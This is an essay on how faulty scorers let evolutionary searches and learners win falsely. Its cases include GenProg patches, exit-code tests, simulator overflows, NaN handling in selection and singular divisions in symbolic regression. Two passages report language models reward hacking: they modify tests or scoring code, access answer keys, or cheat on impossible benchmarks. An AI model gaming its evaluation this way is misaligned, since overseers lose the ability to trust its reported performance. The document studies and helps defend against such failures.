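| Test failed normally | 256 | 1 |
| Segmentation fault | 11 or 139 | 0 |

Weimer says only that the error involved bit shifting, so this is the simplest mistake that fits. It would also explain why nobody noticed the fault beforehand. GenProg first checks that the original program passes the tests it should pass and fails the ones that show the bug. A wrapper with this mistake reads ordinary passes and failures correctly, so it would get through that check unless the original bug was a crash. The search then tries many broken programs, some of which are bound to crash.

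If a test checks only the exit code, a candidate can get the same false pass without crashing, by exiting with code 0 before it has done any work. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that some of the tests behind GenProg's published results checked for an exit code of 0 and ignored the output.

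Qi and colleagues examined the published patches of GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, by rerunning the patched programs and looking at their actual output. RSRepair uses random search, so the problem is not limited to evolution.

| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | Correct output on the existing tests | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
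| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg had supposedly repaired, none of the reported patches produced the correct output, even on the inputs used to test them. Qi and colleagues blame errors in the evaluation code, mainly tests that did not check output. Unlike the anecdotes, these figures come from a systematic check of published results, so they are the best evidence in program repair of how much a faulty scorer can distort results. The figures do not show how many of the 37 involved an early exit, because a program that ran to the end and printed the wrong answer could also return 0.

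Most of the patches that gave correct output on the tests were still poor. Of GenProg's 110 such patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality, either by deleting code or by adding a return or exit statement. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it did at least as well as the other systems, with correct output on the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3. When they reran GenProg on the cases where it had gone wrong, with corrected scripts and extra tests, it produced no patches. Either GenProg could not reach correct patches, or the score gave it too little guidance to find them. For most of the defects, only one test failed at the start, so a candidate could not get partial credit for a fix.

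Ending early is not in itself a sign of an exploit. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, gives the example of a variant that prints one value and exits. Schulte and colleagues used a similar small program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers but runs forever if the first is 0 and the second is not. The correct answer is then the second number, so a variant that prints it and exits would fix the bug. That variant would also print 18 for the inputs 12 and 18, where the answer is 6, and any test that checks that output would reject it.

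In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues partly defend patches that remove functionality. They accept that tests only partly specify what a program should do, and that a program can always pass them without being correct, but argue that how much this matters depends on how people will use the patch. One GenProg repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server, stopped an attack by removing a faulty loop. Removing it limited the server to request tags up to 127, but this made no practical difference because the software defines only 30 tags. Another repair closed a security hole but disabled some text replacements. In a test with 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero.

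This is a reasonable defence of some of the 104 patches. A user facing an attack at night may well prefer a server with one feature missing to a vulnerable one. The defence doesn't apply to the 37 defects for which no patch gave correct output on the tests, because nobody wanted a repair that failed the tests. A patch that passes only because the scoring code never read its output is an exploit for any user, whereas a patch that removes a feature may be an exploit for some users and not for others.

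Language models now cause similar problems for evaluators, although they find the flaws in a different way. NIST reports that the evaluation organisation METR saw models trying, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, or by gaining access to the answers used to check their work. GenProg's file deletions were a similar kind of failure. A candidate that can run code on the machine that scores it may be able to change how it is scored. NIST considers this problem particularly acute for models that can write and run their own programs.

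### Missing evidence scored as success

In most of these cases, the evaluator checked for signs of failure and recorded success when it found none, so a missing result counted as a good one. The sorting test checked for a pair of numbers in the wrong order. The file comparison checked for differences from a correct answer that no longer existed. The PHP wrapper checked for a nonzero exit code, which a crashed program never set.

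This is an easy mistake to make when writing tests for human programmers. A programmer who fixes a sorting routine will hardly ever return an empty list, so a test that accepts one may do no harm for years. Weimer gives two similar examples of tests that a program can pass by doing nothing. One checks that the program finishes within ten seconds, and the other checks that a certain bad phrase is missing from its output.

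He suggests asking whether an empty program, a program that never ends or a program that always crashes could pass a test. An empty program would have exposed the faults in the sorting test and the tests that read only the exit code, and a program that always crashes would have exposed the fault in the PHP wrapper. But none of the three would have exposed the fault involving the deleted files, because they all fail that test until a candidate deletes the correct answers. Finding that fault requires a separate check of what the test returns when its reference data are missing.

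According to NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating by language models. The tasks have no legitimate solution, so a model can pass only in some unintended way. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Crashes are harder to score in tournaments than in tests. A repair that produces no output can simply fail its test, but a game also needs a result for the other player. If a crash did not count as a loss, a program in a losing position could crash to avoid defeat. But if one player's loss is the other's win, counting the crash as a loss rewards an opponent that caused it. The organiser can avoid this by scoring the players separately, giving the crashed program a loss and withholding its opponent's win until somebody has looked at the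 game.

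## Calculation: how a score formula runs to infinity

In the tournament and program-repair cases, a player, a file or a test result was missing. In William Punch's search for low-energy carbon structures, the evaluator ran normally but returned a wrong number, because the search had reached arrangements that the energy formula did not cover. A few lines of arithmetic show how this happens with energy formulas and other scores.

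### Carbon atoms at a single point

Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists working with Punch had a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms and hoped to find a new structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. After the search put every atom at the same point, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed this. The physicists patched the model, but the next run again produced very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

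Lehman and colleagues do not name the model. The Buckingham potential, a common formula for the energy of two atoms that have no chemical bond between them, is a useful stand-in. It was almost certainly not the physicists' own model, because chemical bonds hold a buckyball together and this formula leaves them out. For two atoms at distance r, the energy is

E(r) = A·exp(−B·r) − C/r⁶

The first term is the repulsion between overlapping electron shells, and the second is a weak attraction. As r shrinks to zero, the repulsion rises only to A, but the attraction grows without limit, so the total falls to minus infinity.

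*Experimental Determination of the Interaction Potential between a Helium Atom* (2021), a study of helium trapped inside buckyballs, gives a version with published constants from the molecular modelling program MM3. The energy, in units that depend on the pair of elements, is 290,000·exp(−12.5x) − 2.25/x⁶, where x is the distance between the atoms divided by the sum of their radii. That sum is roughly 0.4 nanometres for two carbon atoms.

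| x | Repulsion | Attraction | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | −2.25 | −1.17 |
| 0.5 | 560 | −144 | 416 |
| 0.27 | 9,923 | −5,808 | 4,116 |
| 0.2 | 23,805 | −35,156 | −11,352 |
| 0.1 | 83,086 | −2,250,000 | −2,166,914 |
| 0.01 | 255,924 | −2.25 × 10¹² | −2.25 × 10¹² |
| 0 | 290,000 | −∞ | −∞ |

At ordinary distances the formula gives sensible energies, which are lowest at x = 1 and rise as the atoms move closer together. But the energy peaks at about x = 0.27 and drops steeply at shorter distances. At x = 0.2, a pair of atoms scores about 9,700 times better than a pair at its natural spacing.

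Chemists know about this, and the published formula carries a condition limiting it to x of about 0.302 or more, just outside the peak. A programmer who copied the formula without the condition would get correct energies for every realistic structure. *Interatomic Potential Models for Nanostructures* (2004), a review of such formulas, states that the exponential repulsion dominates at very small separations and makes the energy strongly positive. With the MM3 constants, this is true for x between 0.22 and 0.88 but false below 0.22. The review also says that a good formula should describe, at least qualitatively, structures outside the data used to fit it. No experiment provides data on atoms that share a position, so a carefully vetted model could still fail there.

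A simulation of moving atoms would seldom bring two atoms closer than 0.22, because they would first have to climb over the peak. An evolutionary search can skip the peak because it scores whole arrangements without moving the atoms from one to the next. If it starts with 60 atoms scattered at random in a cube three units wide, on average about three of the 1,770 pairs will be closer than 0.22. Most of the first generation would therefore contain at least one pair with a false energy, and selection would favour the arrangements with the closest pairs.

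Double-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so this is the smallest nonzero distance between two atoms with coordinates in that range. At that distance the formula gives about −1.9 × 10⁹⁴. At zero distance it jumps to minus infinity in C or NumPy, while plain Python stops with an error. A patch that only forbade identical positions would still let the search reach a score of about −1.9 × 10⁹⁴.

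In Punch's case, the search put all the atoms together, which suggests that the model returned finite numbers. If one pair of atoms at the same point had scored minus infinity, the search would have gained nothing by moving the other atoms there, because minus infinity minus any ordinary number is still minus infinity. If each close pair had a very low but finite energy, every extra atom would have improved the score, up to 1,770 close pairs for 60 atoms. This evidence is weak, because the account is short and something else in the model may have drawn the atoms together.

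Other formulas can fail by producing NaN. The helium study also uses the Lennard-Jones potential, 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶], in which the repulsion grows faster than the attraction as the atoms approach. The energy rises to plus infinity as they meet, so a search for low energies should avoid that region. But at exactly r = 0, a computer evaluating the formula as written subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives a NaN that can enter the population. The algebraically equivalent 4ε·s·(s − 1), with s = (σ/r)⁶ computed first, correctly gives plus infinity.

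### Free energy from a time step

Numerical errors also produced false scores when Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that swim. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator used the simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when body parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly, which gave them "free energy" and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

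The Euler method advances a simulation in steps of length h and assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step. Take a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with position x, speed v and angular frequency ω, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. Its acceleration is −ω²x, so one step is

new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

For a part of unit mass, the energy is ½(v² + ω²x²). Substituting the new values gives

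½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = ½(v² + ω²x²)(1 + h²ω²)

because the terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel. So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω², whatever the position and speed. A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant.

One step by hand shows where the extra energy comes from. With h = 0.01, ω = 10, x = 1 and v = 0, the energy is 50. After the step, x is still 1 and v is −1, so the energy is 50.5. The part has gained kinetic energy, but the method has not yet moved it inwards, so it has lost no potential energy.

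The small errors multiply over 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds. In water, drag should also remove energy. If drag slows the part by c·v per second, the energy factor per step becomes 1 − hc + h²ω² on average over a swing. The last column uses c = 1. With that drag, the true energy after ten seconds is about 0.00005 times the starting value in every row.

| ω | Swings per second | Energy after 1,000 steps, no drag | Energy after 1,000 steps, with drag |
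|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.1 times | 0.00005 times |
| 10 | 1.6 | 21,000 times | unchanged |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ times | 6.9 × 10¹² times |
| 100 | 16 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ times | 7 × 10²⁹⁸ times |

At ω = 100, the energy without drag doubles every step. Starting from 1, it would exceed the double-precision limit at step 1,024, a quarter of a second after the table ends. In single precision, it would overflow at step 128.

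The column with drag matches the report that Sims's simulator worked well for typical motion. Slow parts lose energy almost exactly as they should, so tests on ordinary swimming would look fine. Parts gain energy only when h·ω² is greater than c, which here means ω above 10. The calculation also explains why small body parts were useful. For a given spring, ω is proportional to one over the square root of the mass, so making a part 100 times lighter raises ω from 10 to 100.

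Small neural networks, not springs, drove the joints of Sims's creatures, so the exact numbers don't apply to them. They also didn't need infinite speed to win, only more speed than the creatures that swam legitimately.

Shortening the time step reduces the growth rate only in proportion. Halving h cuts the factor for ω = 10 without drag from 21,000 to about 150, but doubles the computation. Calculating the new speed first and using it to update the position takes no extra computation and keeps the spring's energy bounded as long as h·ω is less than 2.

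In later work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the candidates could influence the time step. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used a rule of thumb that gave bodies with fewer cells a longer step, to save computing time. Evolution cut the bodies down to a few cells. With a long step, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that pushed them out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. A cell falling at speed v can sink as far as v·h in one step of length h. If the correcting force grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so doubling the step could quadruple the free energy per contact. Cheney's group increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

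Sims also had trouble with collision code. When he evolved jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from 2020, in which Baker and others used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, where their opponents could not use it. Their opponents learned to ride on top of boxes, which involved no numerical error. The designers had left out a rule to stop agents from pushing themselves along when they were off the ground.

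### The cheetah that overflowed MuJoCo

The hide-and-seek agents ran in MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which MuJoCo stopped with an overflow error. The task was a standard benchmark, HalfCheetah, in which a program controls a flat, two-legged simulated animal and earns reward for forward speed. The program learned a model of how the cheetah moves and used it to plan its actions. Zhang and colleagues kept this method but automated the choice of its settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead to plan.

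One of their tools, population based training, is an evolutionary search. The original version ranks a population of learners at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly multiplies the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.2. In this study, a learner's score was its average return over the three most recent trials.

Some of the tuned learners stopped running and started to cartwheel. Repeated cartwheels built up much more speed than running could, and the best runs went so fast that the simulator failed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the work, includes an example of the logged warning, for a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in one of the accelerations at 40.42 simulated seconds. A figure caption in the paper describes a bug that allows the cheetah's forward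 speed "up to infinity". Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a learning curve when a third of its population had halted with the simulator error.

The scores were finite. The five best learners under population-based training reached a return of about 50,000 over 1,000 steps, an average of 50 per step. Because the reward is mainly forward speed, this is about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres an hour. The best tuned settings scored about ten times as high as the settings human experts had chosen.

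In Feldt's braking simulator the overflow produced the perfect score, but the cheetah got its high score before the overflow, which then ended the run. It is less clear how much of the speed came from numerical error. A wheel with a radius of half a metre rolling at 50 metres per second turns through 100 radians every second, so a simulator with steps of 0.01 seconds would turn it a full radian per step. Calculations that coarse are rarely trustworthy. But without air resistance, a simulated animal might reach high speeds legitimately if it could keep adding energy with each turn.

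Zhang and colleagues present the result mainly as a success, saying the agent does so well that it "breaks down" the simulator. This is fair by the benchmark's rules, since the task is to move right as fast as possible. But cartwheeling at 180 kilometres an hour is not a desirable way for a robot to move, and a tenfold increase in this score does not mean a tenfold improvement in control. Lambert and colleagues similarly write that relying on this benchmark as a stand-in for real-world performance has left progress in the field open to gaming.

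A variant of the search avoided the cartwheels by accident, because it let learners go back to earlier checkpoints when their performance dropped sharply. A cheetah has to stumble and fall before it can learn to roll, and the variant replaced stumbling learners with ones that were still running. Its whole population learned to run fast instead, with much lower scores. This kind of safeguard can keep a search away from some exploits, but it would also have blocked a good solution that began with a fall.

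### Scores with a denominator

Many scores are ratios, which are undefined when the denominator is zero. One example is speed-up, the old running time divided by the new one. Suppose the original program takes 100 milliseconds and the clock counts only whole milliseconds. A candidate that takes 0.9 milliseconds starts and finishes within the same tick in 10% of runs. Its measured time is then zero, and either the score is infinite or the evaluator crashes, depending on the language. In the other 90% of runs, its measured speed-up is 100, close to the true value of 111.

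Repeating the measurement can make a zero more likely. Programmers often run a program several times and keep the shortest time, because interruptions from other software only add time. With five runs, the chance that at least one is recorded as zero is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Averaging the five times would reduce the chance of a zero to one in 100,000. Timing 1,000 repetitions as one measurement would remove it, since the total would be around 900 milliseconds.

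A candidate can also bring the measured time close to zero without being fast. In one project, GenProg ran with a limit on processor time to stop runaway computations. Lehman and colleagues report that it produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. That limit was a pass-or-fail check, but a speed-up score based on processor time would have been enormous for the same programs. An evaluator that also measured elapsed time would have caught them.

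The denominator is less obvious when designers score a formula by the correlation between its outputs and the target values. The correlation coefficient is the sum of the products of the paired deviations from the two averages, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. If a formula returns 5 for every input, all its deviations are zero, and the score is 0/0, or NaN. Constant formulas, such as x − x + 5, are common in a random starting population.

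Nearly constant outputs also get strange scores. Suppose the targets are 1, 2, 3 and 10. Outputs of 5, 5, 5 and 5 score NaN, but outputs of 5, 5, 5 and 5.000001 score 0.98, because correlation does not depend on scale and measures only how closely the outputs rise and fall with the targets. A formula that has learned only to add a millionth for the outlier therefore looks nearly perfect. If it subtracted the millionth instead, it would score −0.98. So 0/0 has no natural replacement value here, although a designer can choose zero because a constant predicts nothing. Evolved formulas can also contain divisions themselves, and researchers have tested ways to handle those in controlled experiments.

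### Infinity and NaN in selection

A strange score affects the search only through selection. Infinity is fairly simple in a tournament, as it beats every finite number. NaN is harder, because its effect depends on the order of the entrants as well as on the wording of the comparison. This Python function finds the highest score in a tournament:

```python
nan = float("nan")

def best(scores):
    winner = scores[0]
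    for s in scores[1:]:
        if s > winner:
            winner = s
    return winner

best([nan, 3, 9])    # nan
best([3, nan, 9])    # 9
best([9, nan, 3])    # 9
```

NaN wins if it comes first, because nothing can replace it, and loses in any other position. If the programmer instead writes `if not (s <= winner)`, which means the same for ordinary numbers, NaN always replaces the current winner, and the next score always replaces NaN. The second list still gives 9, but the third gives 3, the worst ordinary score, because NaN replaced the 9 and the 3 then replaced NaN.

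In the first version, a NaN candidate wins a tournament exactly when the first entrant is NaN, and the chance of this equals the share of NaN candidates in the population. Their expected share therefore stays the same from one generation to the next, whatever the size of the tournament, although in a small population they can spread or disappear by chance. An infinite score, by contrast, would spread about as fast as the false perfect scores in the braking example.

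NaN can do more harm if the program copies the best candidate of each generation unchanged into the next, a common precaution against losing good solutions. If the first candidate in the list has a NaN score, the function above returns it as the best. Many programs put the copied candidate at the front of the new list, so it would be chosen again in every later generation, and the log would show NaN as the best score for the rest of the run.

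Selection by rank needs a sorted list, and sorting relies on comparisons too. Python leaves the list 5, NaN, 1, 4 unchanged, because no comparison finds an element smaller than the one before it. A program that takes the last element as the best candidate would rank 4 first and 5 last. NumPy's sort is consistent, but it puts NaN at the end, after infinity, so a program that takes its parents from the end of the list would treat every NaN as the best score. When low scores are better and the program takes its parents from the start, the same rule safely ranks NaN as the worst score.

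Proportional selection is the most fragile of the three. A typical program adds up all the scores, multiplies the total by a random number u between 0 and 1, and goes through the list until the running total reaches that target:

```python
def spin(scores, u):
    target = u * sum(scores)
    running = 0
    for i, s in enumerate(scores):
        running += s
        if running >= target:
            return i
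    return len(scores) - 1
```

With the scores 3, infinity and 9, the target is infinite, the running total reaches it at the second candidate, and that candidate wins every draw. If the comparison were `>` instead of `>=`, the running total could never exceed the target, and the last candidate would win every draw despite its score of 9. The choice of operator doesn't matter for ordinary scores. A single NaN score makes the target NaN, so every comparison fails and the whole next generation descends from whichever candidate happened to be last. The total can also become infinite when every score is finite, since two scores of 10³⁰⁸ add up to infinity in double precision. Some libraries stop with an error instead, as NumPy's weighted random choice does if any probability is NaN.

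The methods also differ in how much the size of a false score matters. Suppose that in a population of 100 candidates, 99 score 10 and one has a higher, false score. The table gives the expected number of generations until more than half the population has the false score, ignoring mutation and luck. The rank method is the common linear one, in which the best candidate gets about twice the average number of copies.

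| False score | Proportional | Linear rank | Tournament of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 49 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Infinity | 1, or depends on list order | 7 | 3 |

Under proportional selection, a false score 10% above the rest spreads slowly, so a real improvement could overtake it. A false score of 1,000 fills half the population in one generation. In tournament selection, the size of a false score affects only which candidates can replace it. A valid candidate that reached 12 would start to displace a false 11 but would lose to a false 1,000. No finite score can displace infinity, and two infinite scores tie, so selection can no longer favor a better exploit over a worse one.

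## Controlled experiments: division in evolved formulas

Symbolic regression evolves a formula to fit a set of measurements. Each candidate combines the inputs, constants and operations such as + and ÷, and its fitness is usually its average squared error on the measurements, so lower is better. The search builds these formulas without checking that each operation is valid, so divisions by zero and logarithms of negative numbers are common. These invalid operations are easy to study because a regression run takes little compute and the researcher chooses the right answer in advance. Nobody can rerun the 1997 braking simulator, but a researcher can repeat a regression run 100 times with one kind of division and 100 times with another, and count the failures.

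### A singularity between two measurements

Suppose the true relation is y = x, and the data are eleven measurements at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Ten are exact, but the instrument read 0.6 at x = 0.5. The formula y = x is correct, and its squared errors add up to 0.01, all from the bad reading. Now consider this candidate:

y = x + 0.001/(x − 0.49)

At x = 0.5 the extra term is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the formula reproduces the bad reading exactly. At the other ten points the term's magnitude is at most about 0.011. The squared errors add up to 0.0003, about 1/33 of the total for the correct formula, so selection favors this candidate. But the formula has a singularity at x = 0.49, and its output grows without limit close to that point. These large outputs don't affect the score because no measurements were taken there.

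The usual remedy is protected division, which John Koza introduced in his early work on genetic programming. *Automatic and Exact Differentiation of Genetic Programming Trees* gives a common definition: f/g if g is not zero, and 1 if it is. Koza wanted every operation to return a number that the next one could use. Protected division does this, but it does very little about the singularity at g = 0.

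| x | Ordinary division | Protected division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (measured) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.491 | 1.491 | 1.491 |
| 0.490001 | 1,000.49 | 1,000.49 |
| 0.49 | infinity | 1.49 |
| 0.489999 | −999.51 | −999.51 |

The two columns differ only at the point where unprotected division gives infinity. Protection removes that infinity, which would at least have been a warning, but leaves the huge finite numbers on either side.

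Testing on new data may not reveal the problem either. With 1,001 test points spaced 0.001 apart, one falls exactly on the singularity at 0.49, where protected division returns 1, and the average squared error is only about 0.004. If the singularity were at 0.4900001 instead, the training score would hardly change, but the formula would be wrong by 10,000 at x = 0.49 and the average squared error would be about 100,000. So the number of formulas whose test error explodes is a lower limit on the number with singularities, and it depends on where the test points lie.

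### Rejecting formulas by their range

Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, proposed checking the formula itself instead of testing it at more points. Interval arithmetic works out the range of a formula's output from the ranges of its inputs, one operation at a time:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The range of a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of end points. The range of a quotient is undefined if the divisor's range includes zero. In the example, x runs from 0 to 1, so x − 0.49 runs from −0.49 to 0.51. Because that range includes zero, the program gives the formula the worst possible fitness without having to find the value of x that makes the divisor zero.

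The method can reject safe formulas because it treats every appearance of x as a separate quantity. If x is between 0 and 1, the method puts x − x between −1 and 1. If x is between −2 and 2, it puts x·x between −4 and 4, so it rejects 1/(1 + x·x), even though the divisor is never below 1. Giving the search a squaring operation, with a range of 0 to 4 here, solves this case.

*Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) compared four methods on Keijzer's 15 test problems, with 150 runs per problem for each method. The first, the baseline, used protected division. The second used Keijzer's interval check together with linear scaling, which finds the best multiplier and constant for each formula by least squares before scoring it. The third replaced interval arithmetic with affine arithmetic, which tracks when terms depend on the same variable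 and so correctly finds that x − x is zero. The fourth also rejected formulas whose possible outputs strayed too far from the training targets. If the targets ran from 0 to 10, for example, it allowed outputs between −5 and 15.

The table shows the percentage of runs whose final formula did worse on the test data than simply predicting the average every time.

| Target | Protected division | Interval check | Affine check | Affine check and output limit |
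|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3x·sin(2πx), x from −1 to 1 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, x from −3 to 3 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √x | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xy + sin((x − 1)(y − 1)) | 83 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 6·sin(x)·cos(y) | 98 | 33 | 43 | 4 |
| 8/(2 + x² + y²) | 84 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 problems | 42 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

A formula can be worse than the average without a singularity, so not all of these failures are explosions. Pennachin and colleagues therefore also used Keijzer's stricter criterion, an average squared error above 100,000 on the test data. With protected division, some runs exceeded this threshold on 12 of the 15 problems, including 71% of runs on 6·sin(x)·cos(y). With the interval check, the rate was at most 2% on any problem, and with the output limit it was zero.

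The baseline had neither linear scaling nor a range check, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Pennachin and colleagues say that neither was reliably robust by itself. On some problems, the output limit clearly worsened the final fit to the training data. On 6·sin(x)·cos(y), for example, the error was 53%, compared with 33% for the affine check alone. A sequel, *Improved Time Series Prediction and Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic*, extended the method to two forecasting problems.

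The linear scaling step also contains a division, which fails for constant formulas as correlation scores do. Pennachin and colleagues discarded any formula whose outputs had a variance below 10⁻⁷ or above 10⁷. That rule would have discarded the formula described earlier that returned 5, 5, 5 and 5.000001.

### Three different failure rates for one problem

The three groups got quite different results for the target x^y, with both inputs between 0 and 1. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) reports that Keijzer's system without interval arithmetic failed to find a meaningful solution in 98% of runs. In Dick's own experiment, 82 of 100 runs with ordinary division and logarithms failed. Pennachin and colleagues saw explosions in at most 7% of their runs.

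The experiments differed in several ways. Dick trained on 20 random points and tested on 10,000, while Pennachin and colleagues trained on 100 and tested on a coarse grid with a spacing of 0.1, which would miss many singularities. Dick's formulas could also contain logarithms. Pennachin and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because Keijzer's system was better at fine-tuning constants, which would have helped it fit the training data but also place a singularity exactly between two training points. They did not test this. If they are right, the stronger search generalized worse because it was better at lowering the training error.

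Some of Dick's 82 failures may have been nearly perfect formulas. Several runs, with protected or ordinary operations, found exp(y·log x) or something very close to it. This formula equals x^y except at x = 0, where the logarithm is undefined. Floating-point arithmetic still gives the correct answer of 0 when x = 0 and y > 0, because log 0 evaluates to minus infinity and the exponential of minus infinity is 0. But at x = y = 0 the formula computes 0 × ∞, which is NaN. If the software continues after log 0, that one NaN among 10,000 test points makes the average error NaN too. Interval arithmetic rejects this formula regardless of the data, so a search that uses interval arithmetic cannot return the most natural exact answer.

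### What the filter does to the search

Dick's comparison is better controlled than the earlier one, because the versions differed only in how they handled undefined operations. The interval check produced much better test results on x^y than either protected or ordinary operations, but a worse fit to the training data. The fit seems to be worse because the check marks many candidates as invalid, which leaves fewer parents to select from. The share of invalid candidates did not fall much over 250 generations, even though selection worked against them.

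Crossover and mutation keep producing new singularities. For x between 0 and 1, the formulas 1/(2 + x) and x − 0.3 are both safe, but a mutation that replaces 2 + x with x − 0.3 creates a singularity at x = 0.3. Dick therefore changed the operators that build and alter formulas. After each change, his program works out the range of the operation directly above the altered part. If that range is undefined, the program tries other operations in random order until one gives a valid range, then repeats the check further up the formula. In the example, it might replace the division with a multiplication.

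Dick tested this on eight further problems, with 100 runs each. On most, the repaired search fitted the training data faster than the plain interval check, and on all but two it was about as fast as protected division. On three, even the versions with interval arithmetic produced very bad test errors. This happened because Dick had estimated the input ranges from the training data for the six problems where he did not know them. If the training values of x run from 0.1 to 0.9, the check accepts 1/(x − 0.95), and a new value of 0.95 then makes the formula divide by zero. In the Ozone data set, where the results were worst, the ranges in the training data were typically a poor guide to the full ranges.

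Dick reran the four most troublesome problems with ranges taken from earlier work or measured on the whole data set, and the explosions disappeared. This confirms the diagnosis, but the test is generous because the whole data set includes the test points, and someone forecasting with a formula can't measure future inputs. Dick argues that the limits are often known anyway. A person's age, for instance, cannot be negative and is not known to exceed 123 years. That is reasonable for ages but less so for prices or river levels, where a new record is always possible.

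*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), which uses prior knowledge to improve predictions outside the training range, still includes interval arithmetic among its tools. It repeats the warning that interval arithmetic gives only bounds, with x − x as its example.

### The analytic quotient

A third remedy replaces division with an operation that has no singularity. Ni, Drieberg and Rockett proposed it in *The use of an analytic quotient operator in genetic programming* (2013). The software package HeuristicLab, which offers it as an alternative to protected division, defines it as

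aq(a, b) = a/√(b² + 1)

For large b, this is close to ordinary division, since 6 divided by 3 is 2 and aq(6, 3) is 1.90. For small b it is very different, since 6 divided by 0.1 is 60 but aq(6, 0.1) is 5.97. The divisor is never below 1, so the result is never larger in size than a. In the example with eleven measurements, the extra term would be at most 0.001 everywhere. The formula could not reproduce the bad reading, so selection would not favor it.

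The operation also loses the sign of the divisor because it squares b, so aq(6, −3) and aq(6, 3) are both 1.90. A formula can recover the sign by using the operation twice, as in a·b/(b² + 1), but this takes more steps.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancement of Model Generalisation in Multiobjective Genetic Programming* (Ni, 2013) describes the experiment in detail. It used six target functions with one to five inputs. For each, Ni generated 100 training sets with 30 points per input and random noise, and tested the results on 100,000 new points. Ni compared the analytic quotient with protected and ordinary division under four versions of the search, for a total of 7,200 runs, not counting a few repeats. Many formulas with ordinary division evaluated to NaN, mostly because of 0/0, which disrupted the program's sorting until Ni assigned those formulas a very bad score.

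The analytic quotient had the lowest average test error in every comparison. Some averages for the other operations were enormous, because a few runs with extreme errors outweighed many good ones. Averages summarise such data poorly, and Ni sensibly relied on a sign test, which counts how often one method beats the other on the same training set and ignores the margin. He reported z-scores, where 0 means 50 wins out of 100 and every extra win adds 0.2. The analytic quotient's record against protected division in the two versions that optimised error alone, converted back into wins, was as follows.

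| Target function | Inputs | Wins out of 100, whole population replaced in stages by generation | Wins out of 100, candidates replaced gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| French curve | 1 | 67 | 98 |
| Chebyshev polynomial | 1 | 78 | 99 |
| Scaled sinc | 1 | 95 | 97 |
| Ripple | 2 | 97 | 100 |
| RatPol3D | 3 | 77 | 97 |
| UBall5D | 5 | 97 | 98 |

Ni chose the formula with the lowest test error from each final population. This is impossible in practice because it requires the test answers, and it makes all the methods look better than they are. Even so, in some runs with protected division, the best formula in the population had an extremely large test error.

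One of Ni's plots shows a formula with protected division that passes close to every training point of the French curve and has a huge spike in between. Ni argues that researchers have often wrongly blamed such results on overfitting (fitting the noise in the data too closely) or on a bad run. The distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because in the example above the search acquired the singularity by fitting the noise. But he is right that the two problems need different remedies, since a formula can be simple, fit the data only moderately well and still have a singularity.

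Ni's criticism of interval arithmetic is less convincing. He writes that it examines the regions around the training points and will miss a singularity outside them. But Dick, like Pennachin and colleagues, describes a check of the whole input range, which catches every singularity within it. The check can still miss singularities outside that range, as the Ozone results showed.

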